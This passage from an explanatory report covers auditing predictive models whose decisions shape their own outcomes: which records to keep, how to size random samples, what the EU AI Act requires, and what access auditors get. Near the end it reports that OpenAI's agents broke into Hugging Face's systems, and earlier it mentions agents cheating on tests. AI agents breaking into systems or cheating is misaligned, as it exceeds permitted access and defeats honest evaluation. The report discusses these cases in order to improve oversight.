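| Overrides and the reasons for them | People remember their reasons differently once they know the outcome |
| The probability of any random exception, and which cases were exceptions | Exceptions look like ordinary approvals, so the auditor cannot calculate weights |
| Outcomes, with their source and date | A merged file hides whether a resident or a patrol reported a crime, or whether a clerk copied the software's code |

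An audit can misstate an experiment's result if the log does not mark which cases were random exceptions. In the fraud example, the company let 500 flagged payments through at random and 150 proved fraudulent, a PPV of 30%. Suppose staff also released 300 flagged payments from customers they trusted, and 15 of those proved fraudulent. If the log does not distinguish the two groups, the auditor sees 165 frauds among 800 payments and reports a PPV of 21%.

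Records that omit the model's predictions cause a different error. Suppose each extra point of predicted risk adds half a point to the true default rate, because the lender charges more interest, and a new model's predictions are 10 points higher than the old one's. An auditor who has only applicants' features and outcomes from the old model's time will underestimate defaults under the new model by 5 points, however much of this data there is. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues prove that the error grows with the strength of the effect and the distance between the two models' predictions.

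For a language model, the file should contain the full output instead of a score, the model's instructions and tools, any memory it shared with other agents, and the cutoff date of its training data. Otherwise the auditor cannot tell whether the model had already been exposed to the test or to another agent's cheating.

The organisation should also give the auditor a dated copy of the file at regular intervals, so that nobody can edit old entries unnoticed once the results are known.

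### Matching the design to the route of influence

Fybish and Susnjak point out that one system can have several kinds of feedback loop. A lender's scorecard may hide some outcomes through loan refusals and change others through interest rates, so an auditor may need more than one row of this table. The last two columns refer to the best design.

| Route of influence | Best feasible design | Fallback | Main assumption | Sign that it has failed |
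|---|---|---|---|---|
| A decision hides the outcome | Random exceptions with known probabilities | Comparing lenient and strict decision-makers, or worst-case bounds | The exceptions really were random | Exceptions differ from other flagged cases by more than chance would explain |
| Staff act on a prediction and change the outcome | Random assignment of the action, or random noise in the scores | Weighting past records, or comparing cases at a cutoff | Treating one person does not affect another | Untreated people do worse when more of those around them get treatment |
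| People adapt to the model or stop applying | Random rollout across sites, following the original population | New random samples each year, with a comparison group | Sites do not influence each other | Sites still waiting for the model change when their neighbours get it |
| The output enters the reference data | Review of a random sample by experts who cannot see the output | An archive from before deployment | The reviewers judge independently | Reviewers repeat the software's distinctive mistakes |
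| The response creates new records, as patrols do | Random patrols, noting who reported each incident | A local victim survey | Officers search equally thoroughly everywhere | Searches per patrol differ between areas |
| Users or agents influence each other | Random assignment of whole groups | Separate training data for each version | The groups have no contact | Untreated groups change more if they have more contact with treated ones |

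The fallbacks usually need stronger assumptions than the best designs. Worst-case bounds are the exception, but they may be too wide to settle the question.

### Planning the size of a random sample

For a simple random sample of n cases and a rate p, the 95% margin of error is about

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n).

In Spain, the lender Monedo approved 1,967 applicants at random, and 66% of the loans went bad. The margin is 1.96 × √(0.66 × 0.34/1,967), or 2.1 percentage points. It is wider for any subgroup, even one with the same bad rate:

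| Group's share of the sample | Cases | Margin of error (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 1,967 | 2.1 |
| 25% | 492 | 4.2 |
| 10% | 197 | 6.6 |
| 5% | 98 | 9.4 |

To plan a sample, the auditor rearranges the formula to n = 3.84 × p(1 − p)/margin². A margin of 3 points at a rate of 66% requires about 960 cases. If a tenth of applicants are under 25, the lender would have to approve about 9,600 people at random to include 960 of them. It could instead draw 960 from the under-25s and 960 from everyone else, then weight the two groups by their real shares. This requires 1,920 approvals and gives a 3-point margin for each group, though the overall margin rises to 2.7 points.

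How precisely an audit can estimate a measure depends on the number of cases in that measure's denominator. Sensitivity is calculated only from people who default. A sample of 1,967 borrowers with a 66% default rate includes about 1,300 defaulters, enough to measure a sensitivity of 70% to within 2.5 points. If only 5% defaulted, there would be 98, and the margin would be 9 points.

A larger sample does not make up for lost outcomes. If the lender loses track of a tenth of its randomly approved borrowers and 66% of the rest default, the default rate for the whole sample could be anywhere from 59% to 69%.

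### What the law requires

The European Union's AI Act applies its main duties to uses it classifies as high-risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page lists credit scoring among these uses, along with AI safety components in products such as surgical robots.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires the instructions for a high-risk system to declare its accuracy and the measures used, and requires the system to perform consistently throughout its life. It addresses feedback loops only for systems that "continue to learn" after release, whose developers must reduce as far as possible the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs. A hospital model with fixed parameters falls outside this rule, even if its warnings change every patient's treatment. The article does not specify whether a scorecard that a lender retrains once a year counts as continuing to learn.

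Article 15 will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* postponed the start to these dates, partly because technical standards were late. Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt from the high-risk rules unless their design changes significantly afterwards, although those meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030. A private lender could therefore use an old scorecard for years without being subject to Article 15's rule on feedback loops.

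Article 72 of the EU AI Act (Chapter IX) requires developers to monitor high-risk systems after release. They must collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life and check whether the system still meets requirements such as those in Article 15. The 2026 amendments did not postpone Article 72, which has applied since 2 August 2026, but developers have little to check against until Article 15 applies. The Commission must publish guidance with a voluntary template for monitoring plans by 2 September 2027, whereas the original Act called for a binding template.

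Monitoring accuracy requires some outcome data, but Article 72 provides only that organisations using a system "may" supply data, and it does not mention the missing outcomes of people the system turned away. It also excludes sensitive operational data held by police. Lenders and medical device makers may add the monitoring to plans they already have under other laws.

Neither article specifies the estimand. In the earlier hospital example, the developer could declare a PPV of 50% for patients without extra treatment or 25% for patients as staff treated them. The consistent-performance requirement could count against a model whose recorded PPV fell because the treatment worked, and in favour of one whose PPV held steady while patients came to harm. Technical standards might settle this, but the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, lists only one published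 standard for high-risk systems, on quality management. Until more are published, a hospital can specify the estimand in its contract with the developer.

The Act also sets a short minimum period for keeping automatic logs. According to the text reproduced by DATUREX, a German data-protection firm, developers must keep them for a period suited to the system's purpose and at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. Six months is long enough to check a model that predicts 30-day readmissions, but not one that predicts defaults over two years.

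Rules for medical devices are similarly general. British law has required manufacturers to have a post-market surveillance plan and system since 16 June 2025, with duties proportionate to each device's risks, according to RAPS's *Euro Roundup*. Under European guidance from December 2025, summarised in IPN's *MDCG 2025-10*, plans should include proactive data collection and defined methods. A manufacturer could meet these requirements and still compare a forecast of untreated risk with the outcomes of treated patients.

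### Two ways to report a result

Suppose a lender approves 1,967 applicants at random and about 1,298 default. Its scorecard would have rejected 1,400 of the 1,967, including 1,120 of the defaulters. An overstated finding might read:

> The scorecard is 80% accurate and treats all age groups fairly. Defaults have fallen since its launch, which proves that it protects borrowers.

The evidence supports a narrower finding:

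> Between January and June 2025, the lender approved 1,967 applicants at random, whatever their score. Version 3 of the scorecard would have rejected 1,400 of them. Of those 1,400, 80% fell at least three months behind on a standard loan of up to $500 within a year (95% interval: 78% to 82%). The sample included only 197 applicants under 25, too few to rule out a moderate difference between age groups. The auditors did not measure whether using the scorecard reduces defaults.

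The 80% figure is a positive predictive value. The scorecard classified 77% of the applicants correctly and caught 86% of the defaulters, so "80% accurate" could mislead a reader about either of those rates. The second finding also gives the loan size, the period and the scorecard version, because a change in any of them could change the result. The claim about protecting borrowers relies only on a before-and-after comparison, which cannot separate the scorecard's effect from ordinary drift.

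### Who pays for the measurement

A sample of 1,920 random approvals would cost a lender about $154,000, based on the earlier estimate of a loss of about $80 per approval. That is 77 cents per applicant for a lender with 200,000 applicants a year and $7.70 for one with 20,000, because small lenders need about as large a sample as big ones. Small lenders that use the same scorecard could share a sample, provided their applicants and loan terms are similar.

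The lender and the borrowers who default bear this loss, while much of the benefit goes to people the lender would otherwise have wrongly refused. Lenders therefore have a reason to measure less than the public would want. The 2026 amendments deal with other costs. When a high-risk system supervised by the Commission's AI Office needs an outside assessment before release, the developer pays for it. The AI Office can also recover its enforcement costs from companies that break the rules.

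### Keeping data on people the lender rejected

An auditor needs records of rejected applicants to estimate how a scorecard would perform on all applicants, but these people never became customers and may expect the lender to delete their details. The lender could keep a random tenth of the rejected applications, with names replaced by codes, and delete the rest. The auditor would count each kept record ten times. If the lender rejects 100,000 people a year, the 10,000 records it keeps are enough to estimate the share of rejected applicants with any given feature to within one percentage point. A third party could hold the key to the codes in case the auditor later needs to match applicants to credit bureau records.

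Information such as ethnicity or health needs more protection. The European Union's amendments allow organisations to use it in exceptional cases to detect and correct bias, and specifically mention systems whose outputs influence later inputs. The organisation must show that other data would not be enough, and it must not pass the information to others. An outside auditor may therefore have to send the analysis code to the lender and receive only the totals. The organisation must also delete the information once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first. Deletion could prevent anyone from checking whether the correction lasted, so the auditor and the lender should agree beforehand on a follow-up test that must be run before the information is deleted.

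### When the audited company controls access

The records an auditor needs are often spread across several organisations. For example, a vendor has the model versions, a hospital has the treatment records, and a registry may have the death records. *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild (2026)* notes that internal teams have the deepest technical access, while outsiders often see behaviour that does not appear in controlled tests.

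*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) tests how much auditors gain from seeing inside a model, asking it more questions and having more computing power. More questions and computing power helped more than inside access when auditors were estimating the gap between two groups' average predictions. But inside access was decisive for detecting a developer who passed off the model's answer to one input as its answer to another. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors could sometimes accept more data or computing power instead when a company refuses to give them inside access.

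That exchange has limits when a model affects the outcomes it is judged against. The fairness test used small artificial models and a measure that depends only on predictions. An auditor comparing error rates also needs outcomes, and querying a credit model, however many times, cannot show whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

Companies can also restrict what an investigation covers. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, three researchers carried out the only external investigation. According to Goyal and colleagues, the researchers had six days at OpenAI's offices and seven questions agreed in advance. They could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could remove non-public information from their report. Readers need to know about such limits to judge what the investigators could have missed, though the limits do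 not make the findings wrong.

Confidentiality does not have to prevent auditors from getting deeper access. *Frontier AI Auditing (2026)* recommends giving them incident reports, decision logs and interviews with staff, and protecting secrets by having the auditors work on company premises or on monitored devices. *A Chain Is Only as Strong as Its Weakest Link (2026)* points to a medical device auditing programme that gives regulators full access, even though that industry also has intellectual property to protect.

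For some systems, the AI Office can order a company to keep data, explain how its system works and admit independent auditors. These include systems built into the largest online platforms and many systems whose developer also made the underlying general-purpose model, but generally not banks' scorecards. If nobody recorded the probability of a random exception, the company cannot recover it, even under such an order. The auditor should therefore draw the random exceptions, or at least check the draw as it happens, and later trace a sample of log entries back to the original loan agreements or medical notes.
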